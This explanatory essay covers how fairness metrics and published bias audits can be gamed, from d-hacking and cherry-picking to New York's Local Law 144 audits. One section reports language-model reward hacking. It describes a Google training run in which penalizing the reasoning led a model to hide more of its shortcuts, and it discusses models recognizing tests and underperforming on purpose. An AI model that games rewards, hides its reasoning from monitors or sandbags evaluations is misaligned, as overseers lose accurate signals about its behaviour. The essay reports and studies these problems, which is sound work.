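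Lum and colleagues also trained a model on Adult, a widely used set of 1994 census records, and tested it on about 14,650 people. Only about 15 of them were in the oldest age group. True positive rates varied significantly by race and by age under a conventional calculation. After the team corrected for random variation within each group, they could no longer rule out that the rates were equal.

A drop from 0.638 to 0 can therefore mean either that the evaluator removed noise or that they hid a real disparity. Merging groups can hide a disparity. If the true positive rate is 60% for white people, and 80% and 40% for two minorities with equally many insured people, combining the minorities gives them a rate of 60%, and the 40-point gap disappears. Simson and colleagues found that the choice of grouping could consistently mask this kind of disparity across their models. Leaving out the small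 groups does not solve the problem either. Lum and colleagues warn that it excludes people who may already be marginalized from the check that is supposed to protect them.

The 94.51% figure is good evidence that the reported score is easy to change, but it doesn't estimate how many models had serious hidden discrimination. A multiverse analysis with a minimum group size, or with intervals around each score, would come closer to estimating that.

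### Which choices people would really make

The spread also depends on which options the analyst includes in the multiverse. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applies the method to computational social science, cautions that even an elaborate multiverse rests on subjective decisions. It cites a critic who objected that most of the 3.6 billion combinations in one analysis were inferior and made the results look more uncertain than they were.

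The same objection applies, on a smaller scale, to the 28 evaluations. Testing on citizens alone could be sensible for a programme open only to citizens, but testing on San Francisco alone would be hard to defend if the model were going to be used elsewhere. Simson and colleagues "strongly discourage" leaving out racial groups, but included the option because researchers do it. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) found that removing small minorities, or grouping them as "other", was "surprisingly common" in the research it examined, often for protected attributes.

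This is the closest these studies come to showing how often fairness scores are adjusted, but it falls well short. It covers published research rather than commercial audits, and it doesn't reveal motive, since a researcher may merge small groups to protect privacy or because the estimates are unreliable. The two experiments don't show frequency either, because the experimenters searched for the different scores themselves. They show what an unrestricted developer could report on two main datasets, and Simson and colleagues make no general claim about which decisions matter elsewhere.

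Letting other people help decide what belongs in a multiverse can make it less arbitrary. In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) collected views from the general public and used them to narrow the options for building and evaluating a model.

### Merged outcomes and different arithmetic

Merging outcome categories can also change a fairness score. Most fairness metrics accept only two outcomes, so analysts often combine categories when a decision has more, as with credit tiers. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the Adult data to sort people into three categories: low income with low education, low income with high education, and high income. Merging the last two categories, with the same predictions, reduced the equalized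 odds gap between men and women from 0.334 to 0.091 and the demographic parity gap from 0.323 to 0.049.

Merging categories can also make a model look less fair. When Grazioso and colleagues compared high income with everything else, the gap in accuracy between the sexes rose from 0.037 to 0.125. Mistakes between two merged categories no longer count, which may have benefited one sex more than the other. One known reason three-category scores tend to be higher is that they take the largest gap over all the categories, so for demographic parity, looking at one category at a time cannot increase the gap. But a developer who had to report on a three-way decision could still choose the comparison with a gap of 0.049. The team notes that the EU's AI Act does not specify which categories an examination for bias must use.

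*Position* (2026) argues that conclusions about the fairness of generative models depend heavily on the metric and on how people or software label the output. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) gives weaker evidence that metrics conflict. Its face-recognition experiment grouped people by the first letter of their names, and in its table of results for the four groups, the same group has the lowest accuracy and the highest rates of both types of error.

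Not every technical choice changes the verdict. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and different chips and settings round them differently. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) kept the model, records, threshold and audit code the same and varied the arithmetic. The tasks included predicting income, employment, mortgage approvals and hospital readmissions. Ordinary differences in rounding changed some decisions about people close to the threshold, but changed no verdicts in the unweighted tests planned in advance. The nearest thing to an exception came with records weighted to represent the population, when one gap moved from 0.04999 to 0.0501, just across the tolerance of 0.05.

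Some verdicts changed when Zhang and Chu ran models in the compressed number formats that companies use to save computing power. At high precision, Mistral Small 3.2, a language model with 24 billion parameters, failed an audit comparing men and women on the employment task. In a compressed format it passed, as its demographic parity gap fell from 0.057 to 0.042 and its equalized odds gap from 0.052 to 0.039. Sampling error was large enough to account for either verdict. The compressed version also selected 54% of people, compared with 45% for the original. When Zhang and Chu had it select as many people as the original, it failed demographic parity. A company could audit the compressed version, publish the pass, and then use the original version, which failed, to make decisions about people.

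## Experiments in which the score improves and the outcome does not

A developer can also raise a fairness score by changing the model. Unlike rescoring, this changes some of the decisions people receive, though not necessarily for the better. Favier and Calders, in *When Fairness Optimization Goes Wrong*, describe an employer that must hire equal numbers of men and women from a pool with equally many of each. It hires the five best men and picks five women at random. The selection rates match, but the employer probably still rejects the best-qualified women. The women it hires are likely to perform worse than the men, which could strengthen the prejudice that equal hiring is meant to counter.

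### Goodhart's law and fairness metrics

Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, applies to fairness metrics such as the rates at which an employer selects men and women. An employer that assesses both by the same standards will often select them at similar rates, so similar rates are some evidence of equal treatment. They stop being evidence when the employer adjusts its hiring to produce them, because it can do so without assessing anyone more fairly.

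Much of the software for reducing bias makes a fairness metric a target by searching for the most accurate model whose gap between groups stays within a limit. Weerts and colleagues argue that designing such software means assuming that fairness metrics are an exception to Goodhart's law. They doubt this, because each metric is a crude version of a more complicated idea about equality. For example, a developer can close the gap by treating the better-off group worse, which philosophers call levelling down. Errors in the records can also make the metric misleading. If doctors have often missed a disease in women, many sick women are recorded as healthy, and treating them counts as a false positive. A developer who lowers the recorded false positive rate for women may then be withholding treatment from women who need it.

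Favier and Calders (2024) show in *Cherry on the Cake* how a developer can satisfy predictive parity in two different ways. A college's software is stricter with women than with men, so a higher share of the women it admits graduate. The college has to make the shares equal and does not want to admit fewer men. Suppose 70% of the admitted men graduate, along with 35 of the 40 admitted women. The college could lower the threshold for women and admit those who narrowly missed. If 60% of them would graduate, it would have to admit 70 more women, 42 of whom would graduate, to bring the women's rate down to 70%. Or it could admit just ten women who are certain to drop out. Both methods satisfy predictive parity, but only the lower threshold admits more women who would graduate.

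Choosing the ten is an example of cherry-picking, which Favier and Calders define as selecting someone ahead of a better candidate from the same group. They proved that cherry-picking, which earlier authors had treated as a trick a malicious developer might use, can also result from honest optimization. For a wide range of fairness metrics, the best trade-off between performance and fairness may require it. The college example suggests why. If each place is expensive enough, admitting ten hopeless candidates costs less than admitting 70 reasonable ones, so software that minimizes the cost of equal graduation rates will choose the ten. A developer who checks only the metric won't notice.

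This does not happen with every metric. For demographic parity, equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates, a developer who measures performance in a standard way can reach the optimum by selecting the highest-scoring people in each group, using a separate threshold for each group. Favier and Calders therefore recommend first training a model whose scores are accurate probabilities and then adjusting the thresholds. Anyone with access to the scores can check for cherry-picking by looking for rejected people who outscored selected members of their own group.

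However, separate thresholds can create a legal problem in the United States. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) explains that disparate treatment law covers intentional discrimination and decisions that explicitly take a protected characteristic into account. A company can avoid using different thresholds for men and women by training many models and choosing a fair one.

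### Why companies search through models

Training a model usually involves some randomness, such as which records it learns from and in what order. A developer who repeats the process gets models that are about equally accurate but select different people, which researchers call model multiplicity. If one of these models approves men for loans much more often than women and another does not, a lender can use the second and reduce the disparity with almost no loss of accuracy.

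Multiplicity also matters in court. Even if a company shows that a practice with a disparate impact is a business necessity, the plaintiff can win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that would serve the same business need as well with a smaller disparity. For instance, a rejected borrower might present an equally accurate credit model with a smaller gap between men and women.

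Some scholars conclude that companies should look for less discriminatory models before a plaintiff does. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) adds that there is little reason to expect a model to be fair unless its developers define fairness and aim for it. US regulators have at times encouraged these searches without settling how much a company must spend. In 2020 the Department of Housing and Urban Development said that companies need not accept "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative. In 2023 it said that an alternative does not fail merely because it costs somewhat more. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) quotes both statements and concludes that the law leaves the question open.

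### D-hacking

People searching for a fairer model can mislead themselves. Suppose a lender trains 100 equally accurate models, all of which would approve men ten percentage points more often than women in the whole population. The lender tests each model on the same 500 men and 500 women. If each model approves about half of them, chance gives the measured gap a standard deviation of about three points. If the chance errors were independent across models, the smallest measured gap would be only about 2.5 points. The model that produced it would still have a gap of about ten points among new applicants.

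Suppose that the true gaps also vary, with a standard deviation of three points. The best of the 100 models would show a gap of about zero but have a true gap of about five points. Half of the apparent improvement would be real, so the search would be worthwhile even though the score it produces is wrong. The exaggeration is usually smaller than this because models tested on the same people share some of the same chance error.

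*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) named this effect discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, after p-hacking. A company may do it by accident, or may look for a flattering result to avoid paying for a proper search or giving up accuracy. The paper demonstrated the effect with mortgage records of 2,754 people from Boston and a set of 1,000 German credit records. The researchers split each dataset at random ten times, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. For each split, they trained four types of model, using Fairlearn to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. The table shows the remaining gap in percentage points, averaged over the ten splits, and the gap in the split most favourable to logistic regression.

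| Type of model | Mortgages, average | Mortgages, one division | German credit, average | German credit, one division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

Logistic regression had the largest average gap in both datasets, but the smallest gap in at least one division of each. A lender could publish only that division's result and truthfully say that it had compared four types of model and picked the fairest.

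The mortgage result is more convincing, because the average gap for logistic regression was about twice that of the other models. In the German data, the four averages are within about a point of each other, and each test used only 200 people. If half of them were women and the model approved 70% of applicants, a model with no true gap would still show a gap of about five points on average. Much of the unfairness measured in that data could therefore be noise, and logistic regression may not have been the least fair model.

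The problem persisted when Black and colleagues tried more elaborate software that enforces fairness for subgroups as well as for whole groups. For logistic regression on the German data, the gap was 0.85 points in one division of the data but averaged 9.85 points over five. For a neural network tested on the mortgage data, it was 0.69 points in one division and 10.78 on average.

In all these tests, each new division of the data also meant a newly trained model. The tests therefore show that one good result is a poor guide to how a type of model will perform, but they do not show how a chosen model performs on new people. To test that, Black and colleagues trained and tested models on mortgage applicants in Suffolk County, which includes Boston, then applied the same models to a more rural part of the region. They also trained models to predict income in California and applied them in Tennessee.

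| Type of model | Suffolk County | Rural area | California | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.8 | 12.1 | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Logistic regression | 8.7 | 30.6 | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| Random forest | 1.0 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| Support vector machine | 1.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 11.5 |

All eight gaps grew, and the model that looked fairest in the first location was never the fairest in the second. A lender could not have detected this by checking accuracy, because all four mortgage models were more accurate in the rural area than in Suffolk County.

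The Suffolk County figures are not very reliable. The accuracy rates reported for all four models correspond to whole numbers of people out of 127, which suggests a tiny test set. The income figures are more reliable because they come from thousands of people in each state. But these figures do not show that the models treated anyone differently in Tennessee, since the gap between men's and women's incomes may be larger there, and a model that predicts income would reflect that. Even so, a company that tested in California and advertised the 3.3-point gap to customers in Tennessee would be misleading them.

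Black and colleagues recommend testing fairness scores with the checks that developers already apply to accuracy, such as testing over several divisions of the data and reporting confidence intervals. They also argue that a company that claims to be fair should have to show that its fairness score is not a fluke of one sample, because courts have long required plaintiffs to show this about a disparity.

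### When the search does help

Plaintiffs can d-hack too. Laufer and colleagues point out that someone can always construct a rule that is perfectly accurate on one dataset and has no disparity on another, provided no two applicants are identical. For example, the rule could approve only the people in the lender's old records who repaid, and everyone in the records of later applicants. It would pass both tests but be useless for anyone else. Laufer and colleagues conclude that scores on existing data are not enough to establish whether a model is a less discriminatory alternative. A court should also ask whether the scores can reasonably be expected to hold for new applicants, and should be more sceptical of a very complicated model.

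They found, however, that a simple search worked with fresh data. They trained up to 100 random forests on the Adult census records, each on a different random sample of the training data. They chose the one with the smallest disparity on a second set of people and measured its disparity on a third. Over 2,000 repetitions, disparity on the third set fell on average as the number of candidates grew, and the models became no less useful. The chance of picking the truly fairest candidate also fell. Both results are expected, because a longer search tends to find a better model but also includes more candidates that could score better than the fairest one by luck.

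This result is compatible with the warnings about d-hacking. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) also notes that fairer models found by searching may not stay fairer on new data. The developer needs a third set of people to measure the chosen model's disparity, because the second set was already used to choose it. If the company publishes the disparity from the second set, the improvement will be exaggerated, even if the search did help applicants.

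Laufer and colleagues also weaken the common defence that accuracy makes disparity unavoidable. They measure a model's usefulness as its true positive rate minus its false positive rate, with the false positive rate weighted by how harmful those errors are. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 applicants, with 50% qualified in the first and 25% in the second, and the two rates are weighted equally. A perfect model scores 1 but selects twice as many people from the first group. Selecting another 250 unqualified people from the second group equalizes the selection rates, but it raises the overall false positive rate to 20% (250 out of 1,250) and lowers the score to 0.8. A realistic model that selects 60% of the qualified applicants and 12% of the unqualified scores only 0.48. It is therefore mathematically possible for a model to be at least as useful as the realistic one and have no disparity.

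But the 0.8 comes from a rule that requires knowing in advance who is qualified. An employer doesn't know this, so it may not be able to find such a model with the information it has. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, but that a company with full information could efficiently find a model arbitrarily close to it.

A company also has to decide when to stop searching. Hays and colleagues developed a method that trains one model at a time and puts an upper limit on how much another is likely to help. If c is the cost of training a model and b is the value of reducing disparity by one unit, the company can stop when

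b × (expected reduction from one more model) ≤ c

The reduction is measured in the chosen model's true disparity, so an improvement that appears in the test data only by chance does not count. In experiments with credit and housing data, the gain from each additional model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than ten. A company that says it trained a million models has therefore not necessarily made a serious effort to reduce disparity. Hays and colleagues suggest that a regulator might consider the effort misdirected, since the company could have looked for better data or different inputs instead.

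The method gives companies a certificate to show a court, but it also introduces new settings, b and c, which the company chooses. If the company puts a low value on reducing disparity, it can certify a very short search. The certificate also covers only one way of training models. A court would need to see b, c and the training procedure along with the result.

### When fairer predictions leave people worse off

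Even when the gap stays small on new people, they may not benefit. *Supposedly Fair Classification Systems and Their Impacts* (Jorgensen, Black and colleagues, 2022) simulated what happens to borrowers after a lender makes its predictions fairer. The study used US credit data from 2003 to generate 100,000 simulated people, 12% of them Black and 88% white. The models used a person's race and credit score to predict whether they would repay a loan. Borrowers who repaid gained 75 points on their credit score, and those who defaulted lost 150.

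The team trained four types of model and used two of Fairlearn's methods, exponentiated gradient and grid search, to enforce each of five fairness metrics, for a total of 40 combinations. The table gives the average change in credit score for the logistic regression models, with exponentiated gradient before the slash and grid search after it.

| Metric enforced | Black applicants | White applicants |
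|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 38.9 |
| Demographic parity | −38.4 / −23.4 | 39.6 / 39.5 |
| Equalized odds | −5.8 / −9.8 | 37.7 / 39.3 |
| Equal true positive rates | −15.1 / −4.7 | 39.7 / 39.1 |
| Equal false positive rates | −4.8 / 7.5 | 39.5 / 38.9 |
| Equal error rates | 7.5 / 7.5 | 36.8 / 38.9 |

In 27 of the 40 combinations, Black applicants ended up worse off than without the intervention. They ended up the same in 7 and better off in 6. Their best result was an average gain of 8.3 points, less than a point above the best model with no intervention. White applicants' scores seldom changed much.

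The harm comes from loans to people who are unlikely to repay. If repaying raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, a loan raises the expected score only when the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. At 60%, the expected change is 0.6 × 75 − 0.4 × 150, or −15 points. Equalizing approval rates between groups with different repayment rates can require many loans below that threshold. A bank could then report demographic parity while the additional borrowers fell into debt.

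The size of the effect depends on the assumed penalty for default. If a default lowered a borrower's credit score by only 75 points, the threshold would be 50% instead of two-thirds, and some of the losses would shrink or disappear. The simulation also ignores any harm to people the lender turned away and what borrowers did with the money, such as buying a home they may value more than their credit score. The results show that a lender cannot infer a benefit from a better metric, and that the choice of metric and method can decide whether a disadvantaged group gains or loses. Given the simulation's limits, they don't show that bias mitigation generally hurts such groups.

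Longer-term effects can also be positive. Jorgensen and colleagues cite a theoretical model of the labour market by Hu and Chen in which demographic parity in temporary jobs later leads to a fair outcome in permanent ones, so an adjustment that looks superficial changes people's prospects. To find out whether an actual lender or employer was having a positive or negative effect, a researcher would need to follow the people it selected, because metrics calculated on the day of the decision don't include what happens to them afterwards.

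### Language models and their test scores

Developers reward language models for completing tasks during training, but a model may learn to earn the reward without completing them, for example by altering the test that checks its code. This is called reward hacking, and it is a version of Goodhart's law. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can look there for signs of hacking.

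In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, the frequency of hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

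Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts. Its output would then have mentioned about 89 of them and omitted about 11. By the end, the model would have taken 126 shortcuts, with about 80 mentioned and about 46 omitted. Someone who monitored only the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts and the number omitted had roughly quadrupled.

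A comparison run supports Google's explanation. In that run, the process that assigned the penalty could not see the reasoning, and the model discussed hacking about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. The evidence comes from one small run and does not show that the model intended to deceive anyone. Training penalized certain words, and the model used them less. Google cited the case as a reason for not penalizing what its models write in their reasoning.

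Cheng also noted that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. People did not know this when Google released the model because the test for it did not exist yet. The better a model is at this, the less a developer can conclude from clean-looking reasoning.

A safety score can also rise without any work on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared the results of dozens of language models on tests of safety and general ability, and found that many safety scores rose with general ability and with the amount of computing used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a better score on such a test, and present ordinary progress as progress on safety. The higher score may still reflect a real benefit to users, because a model that knows more may give fewer false answers. But it is poor evidence that the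 company did anything specifically to make the model safer, and the same abilities could make the model more useful to someone who wanted to cause harm.

Companies can also select the version of a model that gets the best score, much as in d-hacking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best result. The paper identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard errors above their true level by chance. If they differed in quality, some of the advantage would be real, and users would benefit if the company released the winning version. Readers of the leaderboard could not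 tell how much of the advantage was luck because they did not know how many versions the company had tried.

The behaviour of some models may also depend on whether they detect a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. This does not prove that models behave differently when they recognize a test, but if one does, even a developer who reports every result honestly will publish a score that does not describe how the model treats its users. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers this possibility in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, under the heading of evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. A model that hid a dangerous ability in those tests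 would look safer than it is, which would favour its release.

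## What published bias audits in New York show

The experiments described so far used public datasets and simulated people. There is less evidence about the software employers actually use, but some comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 requires employers to post the results of bias audits online. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial algorithms.

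The City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. It covers "automated employment decision tools", which are programs that score, rank or sort candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool for a job based in the city only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool. The law places these duties on employers, although most lease the software from vendors. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

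### What an auditor has to measure

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out the audit requirements in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. An audit can therefore reveal a disparity that affects only Black women, which the federal guidelines do not require employers to look for. The rule also contains its own formula for the impact ratio, so the formula would still apply if those guidelines were withdrawn.

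Many tools produce a score, and employers choose their own cutoffs. For these tools, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scores above the median for the whole sample. But an employer may interview far fewer than half of its applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. Their scoring rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, call the median an unrealistic choice because employers set different thresholds in practice.

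The published summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, and each group's size, rate and impact ratio. It must also give the number of people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown.

No audit result counts as failing under the law. One of the rule's worked examples is an audit of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The ratio for white applicants is 0.58, and Asian women score above the median a third as often as Hispanic men. An employer could post those figures and keep using the tool. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, the department explains that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply, but other agencies enforce them.

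### Choices the rules leave open

An employer first decides whether the law covers its software. The law applies only if the software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment, which under the rule means that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases 40% of its decision on the score and 40% on an interview can therefore conclude that it needs no audit, while one that uses the same software but bases 50% on the score and 30% on the interview needs one. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf et al., 2024) adds that the law excludes software whose weights people set by hand, even if they chose those weights in order to discriminate. Applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's conclusion that it is exempt.

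If the law applies, the audit uses historical data by default, meaning records of the tool's use on real candidates. An employer can rely on records pooled from several employers if it contributed its own or has never used the tool before. The department does not require the contributing employers to have hired for the same type of job.

Pooling records from several employers can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose one employer's tool advances 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so the women's rate is 0.5 times the men's. Other employers contribute records of 900 men and 900 women, with 450 of each advanced. The pooled rates are 51% for men and 48% for women, and the first employer can post a ratio of 0.94. An employer can also limit the records to one region or period, though the summary should explain why.

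When there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data, which the rule defines as any data that is not historical. The department has not said what counts as statistically significant, and its only requirement for test data is that the summary describe where the data came from and why the auditor used it. The department bars auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex, for example with software.

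The rule also lets auditors omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the rule's worked example of a résumé-screening tool, only one of the 23 ratios is below 0.8, the one for Native American women. They make up 17 of the 2,571 applicants, so the auditor could omit their ratio. A reader could still calculate it, because the summary must give the group's size and selection rate. The ratio is also weak evidence of bias, because if the tool had selected 8 of the 17 women instead of 7, it would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90.

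### What 116 audits reported

The city keeps no public collection of the audits, so Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities, spent hundreds of hours searching for them. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports. Because some reports covered several tools or jobs, the team counted each combination as a separate audit, for a total of 116. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. An industry report had estimated that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which the law does not necessarily cover.

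Of the reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. The team could not tell which kind the remaining 9% used. Some of the test data had little to do with the tool. In at least one case, the auditor used a standard programming function to generate random scores for imaginary applicants. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so about half of each group will score above the median and every ratio will be close to 1, however the real tool behaves. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

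Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. When they counted each audit's results by sex, by race and by the combination of the two as separate sets, 23% of the sets included a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate below four-fifths of the white rate. The other sets with a low ratio showed no clear pattern.

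Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance. If a tool advances half of all applicants regardless of race, a group of 30 people will still have a measured rate below 40% about one time in ten. An audit can include 14 combined groups, several of them small. The 53% figure is not an estimate of how many tools discriminate, but it does show that many employers published numbers that a plaintiff's lawyer could use against them.

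In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1. This is impossible under the rule, which divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. These auditors had compared some groups with a group that didn't have the highest rate, which can raise a low ratio above 0.8.

Most of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, which audited the vendor HireVue's tools for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. DCI's reports described how it aggregated the data, and the aggregation sometimes produced a different comparison group. The 54% figure thus mainly reflects one firm's disclosed method. In another audit, the comparison group appeared to be the highest among those making up more than 2% of the data.

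Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results in reports that different employers had posted. All of these "silent duplicates" were in DCI's reports, and all but one involved HireVue tools. Pooled data is a plausible explanation, and the law allows it. But applicants to one of these companies often cannot tell how much of its audit data comes from its own applicants.

For 86% of the audits, the team could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to publish it. Some selection rates did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table. The team found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023, and some of them appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. The 12 missing reports are not necessarily violations, because an employer that had stopped using its tool would not have needed a new audit.

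Auditors and vendors nevertheless drew broad conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group. A dashboard based entirely on test data showed every result in green. One auditor said that tools had "passed" various standards even when it did not know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

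### How much the missing applicants could matter

83% of the audits lacked data on race or sex for some applicants. In several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The impact ratios exclude them, so a ratio may describe only a small share of the people the tool assessed.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing people could move each ratio. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants are of unknown race. At one extreme, all x belong to the group and the tool rejected them all. At the other, they all belong to it and the tool selected them all. The group's true selection rate must lie between these extremes:

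s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most selected group gives bounds on the impact ratio. (This holds the other group's rate fixed, which is a simplification.)

The résumé-screening example in the city's rule can be used to test how much people of unknown race or sex could change the ratios. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, or 43.6%, and 412 of 797 white applicants, or 51.7%, the highest rate. The ratio for Black applicants is therefore 0.84. The tool also assessed 250 people whose race or sex was unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170/640, or 26.6%, and the ratio 0.51. If all 250 were Black and the tool selected them all, the rate would be 420/640, or 65.6%, and the ratio to the white rate 1.27. Black applicants would then have the highest rate,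 and white applicants would fall below four-fifths of it, with a ratio of 0.79.

The 250 people who left out their details are very unlikely to all belong to a single group. A milder assumption is that they have the same racial make-up as the known applicants, which would make about 38 of them Black. The bounds also narrow if the auditor reports how many of the 250 the tool selected, which the employer should know. The table assumes the tool selected 120.

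| Assumption about the 250 people | Lowest ratio for Black applicants | Highest ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Any number are Black, and nobody knows whom the tool selected | 0.51 | 1.27 |
| Any number are Black, and the tool selected 120 of the 250 | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| About 38 are Black, and nobody knows whom the tool selected | 0.77 | 0.94 |

Across the published audits that gave the number of people with missing data, 70% of impact ratios could fall below 0.8 under the widest bounds, and 28% could under the milder assumption. Neither figure is an estimate of how many tools have a disparity that large. The 70% figure treats each ratio separately, but those ratios could not all be below 0.8 together, because the same people with missing data cannot belong to every group. For very small groups, such as Native Hawaiian applicants, even a little missing data means the true ratio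 could be almost anything.

But the milder assumption may be too optimistic. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed research on how employers collect this information and concluded that applicants for whom it is missing are unlikely to resemble the others. An audit that lacks it for many applicants is therefore poor evidence of fairness, even if every ratio is above 0.8.

### Employers that published nothing

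To look for audits as a job seeker might, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The searches and follow-up emails to employers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. The sample leaned toward companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers in general.

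The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a published audit might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided that the law does not cover the one it uses. It might also be waiting for an auditor, have posted its audit where the students did not find it, or have an audit it chose not to publish. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether an employer is violating the law because they do not know whether the law applies to it. Of the 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

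The published audits in this study looked better than those in the later, larger study by Gerchick and colleagues. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in this study were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues reported that 53% of audits had at least one low ratio. The gap is smaller than it looks because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits. A full audit has 23 ratios, so if nine in every 386 were low and they were scattered at random, about four in ten full audits would contain at least one.

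Low ratios may also be rare because employers with bad results did not publish them. Wright and colleagues learned of one employer that had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas, then removed it before their study began. The employer did not reply when they asked why. They note that it may have stopped using the tool in the city. But the department's rule requires employers to keep the summary online for at least six months after they last use the tool. If this employer had used the tool for a decision about a job in the city at any time since enforcement began in July, the audit should still have been online when the students searched in the autumn.

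Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad audit. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case could cost much more. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a plaintiff or a federal agency bring such a case. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to risk the city's fine.

### What the auditors said

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on these audits or knew the system well, out of 42 invited. Auditors, in interviews that Wright and colleagues also cite, said that many, if not most, of the hiring tools on the market have ratios below 0.8. More than one auditor said they had clients that paid for an audit and accepted that the law covered their tool, but then declined to publish the result. This is the most direct evidence that employers select which audits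 the public sees, but it is second-hand, and neither paper gives the number of clients that did so.

In the interviews, auditors described several ways the data could be adjusted before publication. One said the city's guidance on sampling was so thin that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that this would be bad faith and that they would never do it. Another reported that some clients were "frugal" with their data at first, but gave full access once the initial results indicated a problem. The extra data may have corrected a misleading sample. Still, if a client supplies more data only when it dislikes the result, its published audits will tend to make its tools look fairer than they are, because it will stop whenever the first sample happens to look good. The rules do not require the auditor to publish the first result.

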